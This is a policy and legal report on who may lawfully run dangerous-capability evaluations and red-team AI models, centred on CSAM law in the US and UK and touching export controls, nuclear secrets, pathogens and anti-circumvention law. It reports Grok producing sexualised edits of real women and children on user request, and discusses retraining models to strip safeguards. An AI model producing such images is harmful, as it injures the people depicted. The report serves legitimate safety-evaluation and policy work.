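# Who may legally test AI for prohibited capabilities: lessons from child abuse imagery, nuclear secrets, pathogens, export controls and anti-circumvention law

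## When a safety test can itself break the law

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. AI companies run these evaluations before releasing a model to decide which safeguards it needs (the training, filters and monitoring that keep it from giving harmful output). Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also run them on "frontier" models, the most capable ones of their time.

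Most safety tests of AI models are plainly legal. Some are, or may be, illegal because the tester has to look for something that the law forbids people to make, hold, learn or pass on. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A tester who gets an image generator to produce it has made it, and the criminal law often makes no exception for the tester's reason. Similar problems arise under the laws on nuclear weapons secrets, dangerous pathogens, exports and copyright, most of which long predate the AI models being tested.

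### Who runs an evaluation, and how

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how to report flaws in AI systems, sorts evaluators by their independence. First-party evaluators work for the developer, second-party evaluators work under contract to it, and third-party evaluators are independent of it. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) report in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the large US developers hire contractors such as Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights for biological testing and also work with UK AISI. Independent researchers mostly test models already on the market, either through an ordinary account or by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that many preferred Meta's downloadable Llama models because nobody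 could close their account for breaking the usage rules.

A team that wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon must first decide which version of the model to test. The finished product will refuse many questions, so testing it shows how well the safeguards hold. This is red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find failures before real adversaries do. But refusals also hide what the underlying model knows, so Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues see value in letting outside evaluators query a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse (*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

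Then the team prompts the model. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Anthropic's biological evaluations include short-answer questions on weapons concepts, long conversations about weapon design, and multistep tasks in which the model works through a realistic attempt to acquire a pathogen. The team collects the outputs and scores them against an answer key, by expert judgement, or by comparison with people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Uplift studies, a more demanding method, compare how well people do a task with the model and with, say, only the internet.

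Afterwards the team stores the prompts, outputs and scores in case it needs to repeat the test on the next version or let someone check the result. It also shares them with the developer's engineers, who need to see the failures to repair the safeguards. Governments and other evaluators may want the findings too. This work tends to be rushed. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

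### Five legal triggers

A safety test may produce output that is illegal to possess. In the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Hansard, 2025), the minister Lord Hanson of Flint warned that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing".

The information used in a test may be secret. Restricted Data is the US legal category for information on nuclear weapons that stays secret unless the government declassifies it. An evaluator who used Restricted Data to write an answer key would put secret information into the test before the model had answered anything.

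A safety test may require physical material that the law controls. Testing whether a pathogen designed by a model would work requires making it, and in the United States only registered laboratories may possess, use or transfer select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a government list.

An American who shows a British colleague in California a model's answer on weaponising a pathogen may have exported it to Britain, because US law treats such a release to a foreigner as a "deemed export", even inside the United States.

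Bypassing a barrier may also be illegal, whatever the barrier protects. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over circumvention, which means bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues count Section 1201 among the risks for researchers who probe commercial models.

These triggers apply at different stages of a test. Circumvention happens during prompting, even if the model's answer is harmless. Contraband laws can apply at every later stage. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists creation, possession and distribution as separate acts that the criminal law may reach, and these correspond closely to generating an image, storing it and sending it to a colleague for scoring. In some places the law applies before anyone has typed a prompt, because it forbids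 possessing a model adapted to produce such images. Rules on secrets and foreign recipients matter most when the team needs an expert to judge the answers or wants to share them. Rules on physical material matter only if the test involves work outside the computer, which is one reason most biological evaluations don't include any.

For several of these triggers, the legality of the test depends on the model's answer, which the tester does not know until the test is over. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a model trained entirely on public data can still combine facts in a way that counts as new controlled information. With images, a test that finds the dangerous capability does so by producing an illegal picture. The tester may have broken the law even if the model refuses, because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, knowingly making the request can itself be illegal in some jurisdictions,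 even for red teaming.

Testers commonly avoid these legal problems with proxy tests, using a lawful or harmless substitute and inferring from it how the model would do on the prohibited task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of measuring how much a model helps people to culture low-risk bacteria. It explains that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish on it, may inadvertently breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

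### How a legal system can let a tester through

A government that wants some of the real tests to go ahead has several devices for allowing them.

| Route | How it works | When the tester learns that the test is lawful | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The prohibition does not cover the act, or the person, at all | Before the test, from the text of the law | The tester, but only for misreading the text |
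| Licence | An authority permits a particular person to do a particular thing, usually on conditions | Before the test, when the authority replies | The authority answers for its choice; the tester bears the delay and must keep the conditions |
| Statutory defence | The act is still an offence, but the law sets out a ground on which the person who did it is not guilty | After the test, and perhaps only at trial | The tester |
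| Safe harbour | A rule or promise protects anyone who meets stated conditions, with no approval in advance | Provisionally before; for certain only if someone challenges the conduct and loses | The tester, if the conduct turns out not to fit |
| Prosecutors' discretion | The act is still an offence, but prosecutors choose not to charge it | After the test, unless prosecutors have published a policy | The tester, who has no right to leniency |
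| None | Nobody outside the state's own investigators may run the test | Before, and the answer is no | The public, which does not find out what the model can do |

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives some people an exemption and others only a defence, in the same section. The section creates an offence, not yet in force when the Act received Royal Assent, of making, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to create child abuse images. An internet provider that merely carries such a program across its network "does not commit an offence". Somebody who possesses the program to investigate crime can be charged, and then has a defence if able "to prove" that this was the purpose. The provider need never explain itself to a court, but the investigator has in principle committed the act that the offence describes, and depends on the police, then the prosecutor, then perhaps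 a jury to accept the explanation. If they do not, the maximum sentence is five years.

Individuals face that risk as well as companies. Under the same Act, a director or manager who consents to a company's offence also commits it. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke and Goger (2026) take a similar view of German law, under which criminal liability for model-generated CSAM may extend beyond the user to the independent developers, researchers and company representatives responsible for the model. An employee deciding whether to run a test could therefore face a personal criminal record, and a general assurance from the employer does not remove that risk.

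A licence settles whether a test is lawful before it begins, which suits a cautious tester. But Bloomfield and colleagues report that US export authorisations can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their evaluations in weeks. Longer-lasting licences would partly solve this, and US agencies can already approve repeated transfers to the same people over several years. Britain has tried combining licences and defences in section 111 of the 2026 Act, which lets ministers approve testers in advance and give them a defence. An approved tester would have the certainty of a licence, even though the Act calls it a defence. This is an authorisation model, in which the activity stays prohibited for everyone except those a public authority has approved, under conditions.

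Under a safe harbour, nobody approves testers in advance. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. An investigation afterwards would determine whether a researcher had done so. Meta and Anthropic, in their policies at the time, kept the final say on good faith, which left researchers with little more protection than before. A company's promise also binds only that company. It can rule out a civil suit under section 1201 or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, but it does not prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

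Writers use the term "safe harbor" inconsistently. Bloomfield and colleagues want US export agencies to create "safe harbors" for "approved organizations" that screen their staff, keep records and submit to audits. That is closer to a standing licence, and it would not cover independent researchers.

The quickest way to protect testers is for prosecutors to promise not to charge them, but this protection is also the easiest to lose. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security research under the hacking statute. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports a proposal for a similar "comfort letter" to cover red teaming for CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who discussed the idea with Mithani, cautioned that a later administration could rescind such a policy. The department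 could also make private agreements with individual companies, but she doubts that this would scale and would prefer a statute.

A permission, whatever its form, covers only the acts it names. *Position* (2026), a paper on why ordinary AI safety methods fit child protection badly, includes a table of who may do what with CSAM. Reporting hotlines may view it and train software on it, but of the groups listed, only law enforcement may generate it. A hotline could therefore lawfully recognise a test's output but not run the test. The United States has no legal route for testing AI for this capability, and Mai and colleagues found in November 2026 that the British defence was not yet operational.

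### What a missing test costs, and what a loose permission costs

A developer whose model passed a test and a developer that never ran it can both truthfully report that they know of no problem. Charnock and colleagues call an undetected dangerous capability a false negative, and they worry about false negatives even where testing is lawful, because outsiders get so little access and time. A legal bar on testing makes the problem worse. The Home Office wrote in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that developers could neither identify when their safeguards against abuse imagery failed nor verify that a repair had worked.

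Filtering one part of a forbidden combination out of the training data may not stop a model from producing that combination. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results with harmless images, in which a model could still combine one concept with another after about 94 per cent of the training data for the first had been removed. These results weigh against certifying a model based on its training data instead of testing it directly.

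There is good reason to believe the law has prevented some safety tests, but no measure of how many. An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that his team would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Companies say little in public about their own practice, possibly because of the same legal uncertainty. Longpre and colleagues collected similar accounts of researchers holding back, but acknowledged that their sample left out anyone whom the uncertainty had deterred altogether.

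There are equally real reasons for caution. An offender with illegal images on his computer could claim that he was testing the model, and the more people a permission covers, the more often that claim will be plausible. Approving testers in advance does not fully solve the problem, since approved testers may misbehave, and the Home Office wanted the power to create a criminal offence for those who break their conditions.

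Longpre and colleagues think a safe harbour carries little risk. Following an earlier proposal for research on social media, they argue that anyone who breaks the rules loses the protection, so malicious users gain nothing. This seems right for disputes over suspended accounts and terms of service. It is less convincing for contraband images, which already exist by the time anyone examines the maker's conduct. With a safe harbour, a prosecutor may also have to disprove the maker's claim to have been testing the AI.

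Pfefferkorn proposes giving immunity only to people a company employs or has under contract. This rule would be simple to check and would keep out most impostors, but it would also exclude independent researchers. Longpre and colleagues record that such researchers have found many of the flaws in models after release, including safeguards that failed when the user wrote in a less common language.

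## Child abuse imagery in the United States: a ban with no exception for testers

The most direct way for an engineer at an American AI company to test whether its image generator will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is to ask it to. In *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn says this technically means requesting the production of child pornography, as federal statutes still call it, and then possessing it. Federal law makes no exception for research or safety testing. Which offence the engineer has committed depends on the image the generator returns.

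### Real children and invented children

The main federal ban covers photographs of real abuse and pictures made by altering an innocent photograph of an identifiable child. In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed governments to ban photographs of real abuse because making and circulating them harms the child they show. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that the federal appeals courts that have considered altered images have mostly applied similar reasoning, since those also harm a recognisable child. Possessing one image of either kind can bring up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the child is under 12.

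In 1996 Congress banned computer-generated sexual images that merely appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), holding that because making the images had harmed no child, the First Amendment protected them unless they were obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a separate obscenity statute, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, under which prosecutors need not show that the child exists. They must show that the image appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. According to an article in Lawfare, sexually explicit images of children meet this standard with only narrow exceptions. Pfefferkorn knows of at least half a dozen cases in which the Justice Department has used the statute over wholly AI-generated images.

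Section 1466A could easily apply to a safety test. Producing a prohibited image is enough to violate it, whether or not the maker meant to show the image to anybody, and the penalty is five to twenty years in prison. The section also punishes attempts, which may include a request that the model refuses. Once charged, a tester could argue that an image made to check a safeguard has scientific value, but the obscenity standard concerns the picture more than the maker's reasons.

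Congress wrote an affirmative defence into both laws, which the defendant has to prove. It protects a person who possessed fewer than three images and promptly, in good faith, either destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. This suits somebody who comes across an illegal picture by accident, but not a safety team, which may make hundreds of requests and has to score and keep the results. Even an engineer who got a single image and deleted it at once could face the production charge, because the defence applies only to possession.

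AI companies may handle CSAM that other people have made in a few ways. According to *Position*, they may compare files with hashes, the digital fingerprints of known CSAM, and in some cases may extract numerical summaries from CSAM found on their own platforms to train detection software. These permissions do not let them generate CSAM. Section 230, which shields online services from many claims over what their users post, does not help either, because it does not apply to federal crimes.

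Prosecutors have seldom used the federal CSAM laws against companies, at least in public, as Pfefferkorn acknowledged to Hendrix. But she and her Stanford colleagues found that legal risk was hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. Their study, summarised in Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, drew on interviews with 52 people, including platform staff, police and legislators. Part of the concern was that employees could go to prison for doing their jobs.

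### What the *Anderegg* ruling changes

In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that one part of section 1466A was unconstitutional as prosecutors had applied it to AI-generated images (*United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026, reproduced by LAW.co). Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of invented children and sent some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing, transferring and possessing the images. The appeals court threw out only the possession charge.

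The court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1969 that a state may not punish people for having obscene material in their own homes. The government argued that these images should be treated differently because offenders might use them to groom children, they might make abuse seem normal, banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and investigators increasingly cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002, and the Seventh Circuit judges, despite some misgivings, considered themselves bound by that decision.

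Testers gain almost nothing from this ruling. The right protects people in their homes, but companies test on their own premises or on rented servers. The production charge against Anderegg stands, and any test that finds the capability produces an image. The government conceded that his images could not be linked to an actual child, but a tester cannot know whether that will be true of an image before seeing it. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

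The ruling may not last, either. Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, added a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for new guidance. He pointed out that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. If developers or users want such images for training, the trade in synthetic pictures could increase demand for real ones. The Supreme Court has accepted that kind of harm as a reason to ban possession even at home.

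### Testing without making the image

In its Safety by Design guidance, the child-protection nonprofit Thorn asks AI developers to red team their models for CSAM, which it counts among the most significant precautions they can take. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai committed to the guidance in 2024. In practice, *Position* reports, developers either test proxy concepts or avoid such testing altogether.

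The simplest substitute is to test for each component capability separately. Mithani describes Thorn's rule of thumb, which is to assume that a model that can draw a child and can also draw a naked adult can combine them. The test is lawful and cheap, and it gives the developer a good reason to remove adult material from the training data. But any general image model trained on both kinds of picture will fail, so the test cannot distinguish a model whose safeguards reliably block the combination from one whose safeguards do nothing.

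A more ambitious proxy test checks whether a model can combine two harmless things that never appear together in its training data. For *Position*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn trained small image models on photographs of celebrities. Some of the people had a certain hair colour and others wore glasses, but nobody had both. The models still learned to generate people with both. How often they did so depended on the number of examples in the training data and, even more, on the method used to generate the images. When the researchers used a method meant to measure what the model could do, not just what it tended to do, over a quarter of the images showed the combination, although only about 6 per cent of the training pictures showed people in glasses.

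This weakens the case for certifying a model by counting its ordinary outputs, since an offender will deliberately try to elicit the capability. The experiment is also far from the real question, because the models were small and the researchers leave open whether larger ones need proportionally more or fewer examples.

Proxy tests cannot establish that a filter will block CSAM, because a filter that blocks a harmless stand-in may still miss the real material. *Position* points out that red-team prompts and guidelines may not reflect how offenders behave. Most organisations cannot view CSAM, and those that can have no public benchmark for comparing their tools. A developer can therefore fix a weakness that a proxy test revealed and still have no direct evidence that the fix works against the prohibited request.

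Another approach is to stop before there is an image. A developer can test the filter that screens prompts without passing the requests to the image generator, but this does not test the generator itself. *Position* suggests research on auditing a model before it has finished forming an image, and on finding the internal components that link children with adult content. Nobody had yet tried such internal analysis as a way of auditing models for CSAM, and finding models to practise on is legally risky. Testers who stop partway would also want legal advice on whether they had attempted the offence.

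Working with organisations that may lawfully hold CSAM helps in some cases. Thorn's engineers told Mithani that when their detection software underperforms, they must wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM, which slows the work. But these partners cannot test whether an image generator can produce CSAM, because only the police may generate it. *Position* notes that police forces can lack the money or technical expertise for such tests.

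The public learns little about this. *Position* reviewed the published documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators and found that only two, OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2, reported an evaluation aimed at CSAM. Five, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no such documentation, though their developers may still have run tests.

### Arkansas tries an exemption

The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) extended the state's CSAM offences to AI-generated images that an ordinary person would take to show a real child. It also exempted images generated "as part of adversarial testing conducted in good faith" to prevent, detect or reduce the risk that AI systems will produce such material. This safe harbour does not cover testing for personal or exploitative purposes, or for reasons unrelated to legitimate safety testing.

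The exemption is narrow. It protects an "interactive computer service", a term from Section 230 that roughly means a service giving many users access to a server. A company with a public chatbot plainly qualifies, but a university laboratory may not, and the text does not mention the employee who types the prompt. The definition of adversarial testing also requires a controlled environment and collaboration with an AI developer, so it excludes a researcher who tests a model without its developer's help.

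A state exemption cannot excuse a federal crime, and almost any AI test is within federal reach. Section 1466A requires some link to interstate commerce. In the *Anderegg* case, the government planned to prove that link by showing that the defendant's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The same argument would apply to an engineer in Arkansas who relied on that state's exemption. Still, the Arkansas law shows that a legislature can pass an exemption for testers in the same bill that toughens the offence.

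### Pfefferkorn's safe harbour and the Grok affair

On Christmas Eve 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, his company xAI's chatbot on the social network X, could edit images. Users began asking it to undress real women and children in photographs, and it often did. Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts to put people into bikinis in ten minutes. At the peak in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026), users were undressing people this way thousands of times an hour. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

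In *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, an opinion piece for the *New York Times*, Pfefferkorn (2026) uses the affair to press for a federal safe harbour. She argues that removing an image after publication does not undo the harm, so developers should find out how users can manipulate a model and close off those routes before release. That takes rigorous testing, and companies hold back because the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) quotes her comparison with computer security, where the Justice Department waited until 2022, after major Russian hacks, to promise not to charge good-faith researchers. She wants Congress to act faster this time.

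She has in mind a short, single-purpose bill that would let AI companies test without fear of prosecution, with immunity only for their own staff and contractors. Her model is the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep their CSAM reports for longer and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

Grok is an awkward example for this argument. A tester could have used pictures of consenting adults to discover that it would undress people in photographs, without making an illegal image. xAI also had warnings. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that *Business Insider* had interviewed about a dozen xAI workers, who had seen many users request AI-generated CSAM months earlier. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports her proposed change to the law but expresses doubt that xAI much wants a safer model. A safe harbour would allow testing but not require it, so a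 company that does not care to test would ignore it. However, such a company could no longer use the excuse that testing is illegal, and a regulator could demand results much more easily.

A bigger difficulty is that most AI-generated abuse imagery comes, according to *Position*, from open-source models, which offenders download and retrain on their own computers. Immunity for the staff of large companies would make commercial products safer but do little about those copies. Testing before release could still help a developer decide whether to publish a model, but it cannot guarantee that the safeguards will survive retraining.

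Testing also puts the testers at risk. Looking at CSAM can cause lasting trauma, and Pixel Envy notes that AI companies often outsource red teaming to contractors in developing countries. An American immunity would not protect those workers from their own countries' prosecutors. *Position* favours letting vetted institutions run the evaluations in secure settings, but concedes that this too would need careful rules against leaks and misuse. This approach is closer to Britain's authorisation model than to Pfefferkorn's proposal. It would expose fewer people to the material, but developers would have to wait for an outside body in the middle of their work.

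Resistance in Washington has been more political. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see safer red teaming as a favour to Big Tech, which they would rather punish. After the Grok affair Senator Josh Hawley told NOTUS, a news outlet, that he knew of no federal law that xAI was breaking, and he wanted legislation to deter the individuals who make such images. That January the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026). In *The ENFORCE Act* (2025), Thorn had promoted a bill to update the federal offences for AI-generated CSAM. Congress has not enacted a safe harbour for testers. In July 2026 *Position* was still asking policymakers to create a lawful route for evaluating models. An American engineer who ran the direct test then would have had only the defence for fewer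 than three images.

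## Child abuse imagery in the United Kingdom: testing by ministerial authorisation

British law has a way to protect the testers whom American law leaves exposed, but by early December 2026 nobody could yet use it. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, let ministers make regulations under the Act that create a defence for people a minister has authorised to test whether a technology can produce CSAM and several other kinds of illegal content. Until regulations create that defence, an engineer in London who makes an image generator produce an abuse image, purely to test it, still risks prosecution for making that image.

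### Two decisions by ministers

Ministers must first make regulations that provide a defence to some or all of the offences listed in section 112, and the Secretary of State must then authorise the particular tester. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations in draft before they become law. An authorisation is an administrative decision, like granting a licence, and needs no parliamentary vote.

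The Act does not specify which Secretary of State decides, and most senior British ministers hold that title. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the press release that announced the power, named the technology secretary and the home secretary. The press release gave AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down, as examples of future testers. In its memorandum on the amendment, the government said that ministers could also authorise staff of the Home Office or another department, which would allow them to authorise UK AISI.

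Section 111 sets no qualifications for testers, so it does not exclude universities or researchers working alone. But Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, talked of empowering "trusted organisations", and an individual would struggle to show the secure storage and staff support that ministers will presumably require.

The Act defines "technology testing activities" as those with either of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material. This is close to forensic work, such as examining a model that an offender has retrained on abuse images. The second is to test whether people could use a technology to create such material even if nobody built it for that, as an AI company does when it red teams an ordinary image generator.

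Both jobs include acts done "in connection with" a test. The phrase probably covers much of what happens after a picture appears, such as storing it, sending it to a second engineer and keeping it to compare with the next version of the model. It less clearly covers using the pictures to train a better filter, which a company would naturally want to do, because the purpose would then be repair rather than testing. Ministers can amend the list of offences but not this definition, so regulations could clarify the point only within the definition's limits.

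### What the defence could cover

The Act defines "prohibited material" as anything in relation to which someone may commit an offence on the section 112 list. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists. The list for England and Wales covers much more than pictures of children.

| What a test might involve | Offences that the defence may cover in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Photographs of child abuse, and images that look like photographs | Making, distributing or possessing them |
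| Drawings and other non-photographic abuse images | Possessing them |
| A model made or adapted to create abuse images | Making, possessing or supplying it |
| Text giving advice on abusing children | Possessing a "paedophile manual" |
| Intimate images of adults | Sharing a real one; creating a fake one, or asking for one |
| Extreme pornography, including strangulation | Possessing it and, for strangulation, publishing it |
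| Obscene or indecent material in general | Publishing it, or sending it over a public network |

Because the list includes text, an authorised company could test a chatbot as well as an image generator. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) cites advice on grooming techniques as an example of what the wider power would let testers look for. The offence of asking for a fake intimate image matters too, because a tester could commit it by typing a prompt, whatever the model did next. The offence of sending indecent material over a public network is probably included because most people reach AI models through the internet.

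The list of offences in section 112 already has gaps. It omits the same Act's offences of possessing or publishing pornography that shows sex between relatives, or sex involving someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. Both offences were still not in force in the summer of 2026, and both have a defence of "legitimate reason", which anyone can use without asking a minister. Section 112 also omits generators of fake intimate images. In July 2026 the law firm DWF's guide to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* listed provisions on those generators as already in force. Ministers can add offences by regulations, again with the approval of both Houses.

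### Conditions, fees and fines

Regulations may attach conditions to authorisations or let the minister set them case by case. They may allow the minister to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and to charge fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. They may also make it a criminal offence to break the conditions, punishable only by a fine.

Section 111 does not itself require secure storage, a limit on the number of images, or any report to the government on what the tests find. Nor does it require ministers to publish the names of authorised testers or hear appeals from rejected applicants. Regulations could add all these requirements, and Lord Hanson of Flint, the Home Office minister who took the bill through the Lords, promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in the debate recorded in Hansard.

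A fine looks mild beside the prison terms for the underlying offences, but the regulations must settle whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. If so, an engineer could be prosecuted for making abuse images because of one badly secured folder. Otherwise, the worst outcomes are a fine and the loss of the authorisation. The UK Government memorandum seems to assume that testers keep the defence, at least after some breaches. It justified the fine as recourse against testers who are authorised but "non-compliant", and there would be little need for that offence if those testers automatically faced the main one. Companies would also find this easier to accept, since few would ask staff to do work in which an administrative mistake could make them sex offenders.

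### From a narrow clause to an open-ended power

The bill that ministers introduced in February 2025 already had a testing power, in clause 63, next to a new offence concerning AI models built to create abuse images. The clause allowed regulations to authorise the Secretary of State, or a person the regulations specified, to carry out tests to investigate such models. It also let testers keep information from the tests. It suited a police laboratory examining an offender's software much better than a company checking its own general-purpose product.

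On 12 November 2025 Lord Hanson tabled the replacement that became sections 111 and 112. It covered any technology and extended beyond child abuse imagery to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. It also applied across the United Kingdom, which he told peers the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice wanted. The Scottish Parliament had to consider whether to consent to the testing defence, among other changes. Ministers in London must consult both administrations before making regulations on devolved matters, but neither can veto the regulations.

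Another change, which attracted less attention, allows the minister to keep outside testers' names unpublished. Clause 63 would have put the names in the regulations, which are public law, but section 111 requires the regulations only to describe the scheme.

The UK Government memorandum gave several reasons for leaving so much out of the Act. The people who need authorisation will change, and waiting for new legislation each time could leave a gap in testing. AI develops quickly, so the rules for testing it safely will need revising. Because the underlying offences are so serious, the Home Office wanted to work out the safety requirements in detail, which it had not yet done. It also asked Parliament for the power to create a criminal penalty while it was still exploring alternatives.

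These are fair reasons for putting technical conditions in regulations. The memorandum said less about individual authorisations, which it called "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" needing no parliamentary procedure. Parliament does not vote on other licences either, and a vote on each tester would be slow. But licensing systems usually make up for this with published criteria, a public register or a regulator at arm's length from ministers, and section 111 guarantees none of these. The location of a store of abuse images should be secret. There is less reason to keep secret which organisations are allowed to create them, and publishing a list would not slow the scheme.

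### Those who need no authorisation

The same Act's image-generator offence, in section 72 for England and Wales, covers online services as well as programs. Ministers already trust AI developers, and the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* assures them that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets offenders who optimise models to create abuse images.

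That is more reassuring for a company selling an ordinary image generator than for its safety team. An important question is whether a model's safeguards survive retraining, and the direct way to find out is to retrain a copy as an offender would. If the team succeeded, it would have adapted a model to create abuse images. This is why the offence is on the section 112 list, and the factsheet explains that the testing defence would let suitable organisations possess such models.

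Some people will have a defence without a minister's approval. Officers of MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ may rely on their agency's functions. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a similar defence for its online safety work, and this also covers its contractors and anyone who "assisted" it. Ofcom might therefore be able to commission outside experts to examine an abuse-image generator without using section 111. None of these people pays a fee or accepts conditions from a minister, but each would have to prove the defence in court.

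The police will use the remaining defence, for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but it protects any "person" with that purpose, in any part of the world. An AI company could argue that testing its model prevents crime. According to the factsheet, the defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies follow those in the Protection of Children Act 1978, the main law on indecent photographs of children, so a company might try the same argument about the images too. The Home Office evidently did not consider this argument safe, since its memorandum describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing or at "significant legal risk".

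Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, UK ministers choose when the offence takes effect in England and Wales, Scottish ministers choose for Scotland, and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice chooses for Northern Ireland. In late August 2026, the official text still marked all three versions of the offence as not yet in force, although ministers could already use their power to exempt testers from it. The delay does not help testers much, because making or possessing the images is already illegal.

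### No regulations yet

As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have laid regulations under section 111 before Parliament or authorised any tester, so there are no published terms to examine. The next steps will take time because ministers must consult Scotland and Northern Ireland on devolved matters before both Houses vote.

Keir Starmer's government, which drafted the power and published the *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* factsheets, left office in 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) now handles online safety, so it is uncertain which department will run the scheme. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, published on 16 November 2026, announced new rules requiring pornography sites to compare uploads with a database of known abuse images, but did not mention testing AI models. Under section 111 the Secretary of State "may" make regulations,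 with no deadline, so ministers could legally leave the power unused.

The problem has grown, although not on every measure. The press release of November 2025 led with a doubling of IWF reports of AI-generated abuse material, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. A report is a web page, which may hold many images. The number of AI images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, while the number in the most severe legal category rose. Video grew fastest, with the IWF finding 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The Home Office factsheet gives the increase as 26,385 per cent, which implies about 13 the year before. IWF (2026) reported more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

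### A permission or a duty

The IWF welcomed the testing power and offered its expertise. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said it "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC also welcomed the power, but said that testing "cannot be optional". She wanted the law to require AI developers to use it.

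In March 2026 Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed requiring providers of online services, including large language models, to assess how likely people were to use them to create child abuse images. Her Amendment 209, which three other peers signed, appears in the UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2026). A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom or, if the Online Safety Act 2023 did not cover the service, to the National Crime Agency (NCA), and 14 days to agree on how to reduce it. Companies required to report to the NCA could have faced penalties of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

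In the Lords debate of 2 March, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), one peer said, "Permission is not enough." Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had signed the amendment, argued that the bill banned models designed for abuse but did nothing about general-purpose models that users can manipulate into producing the same results. Another peer pointed out that a statutory duty to assess the risk would make it easier for parents to sue.

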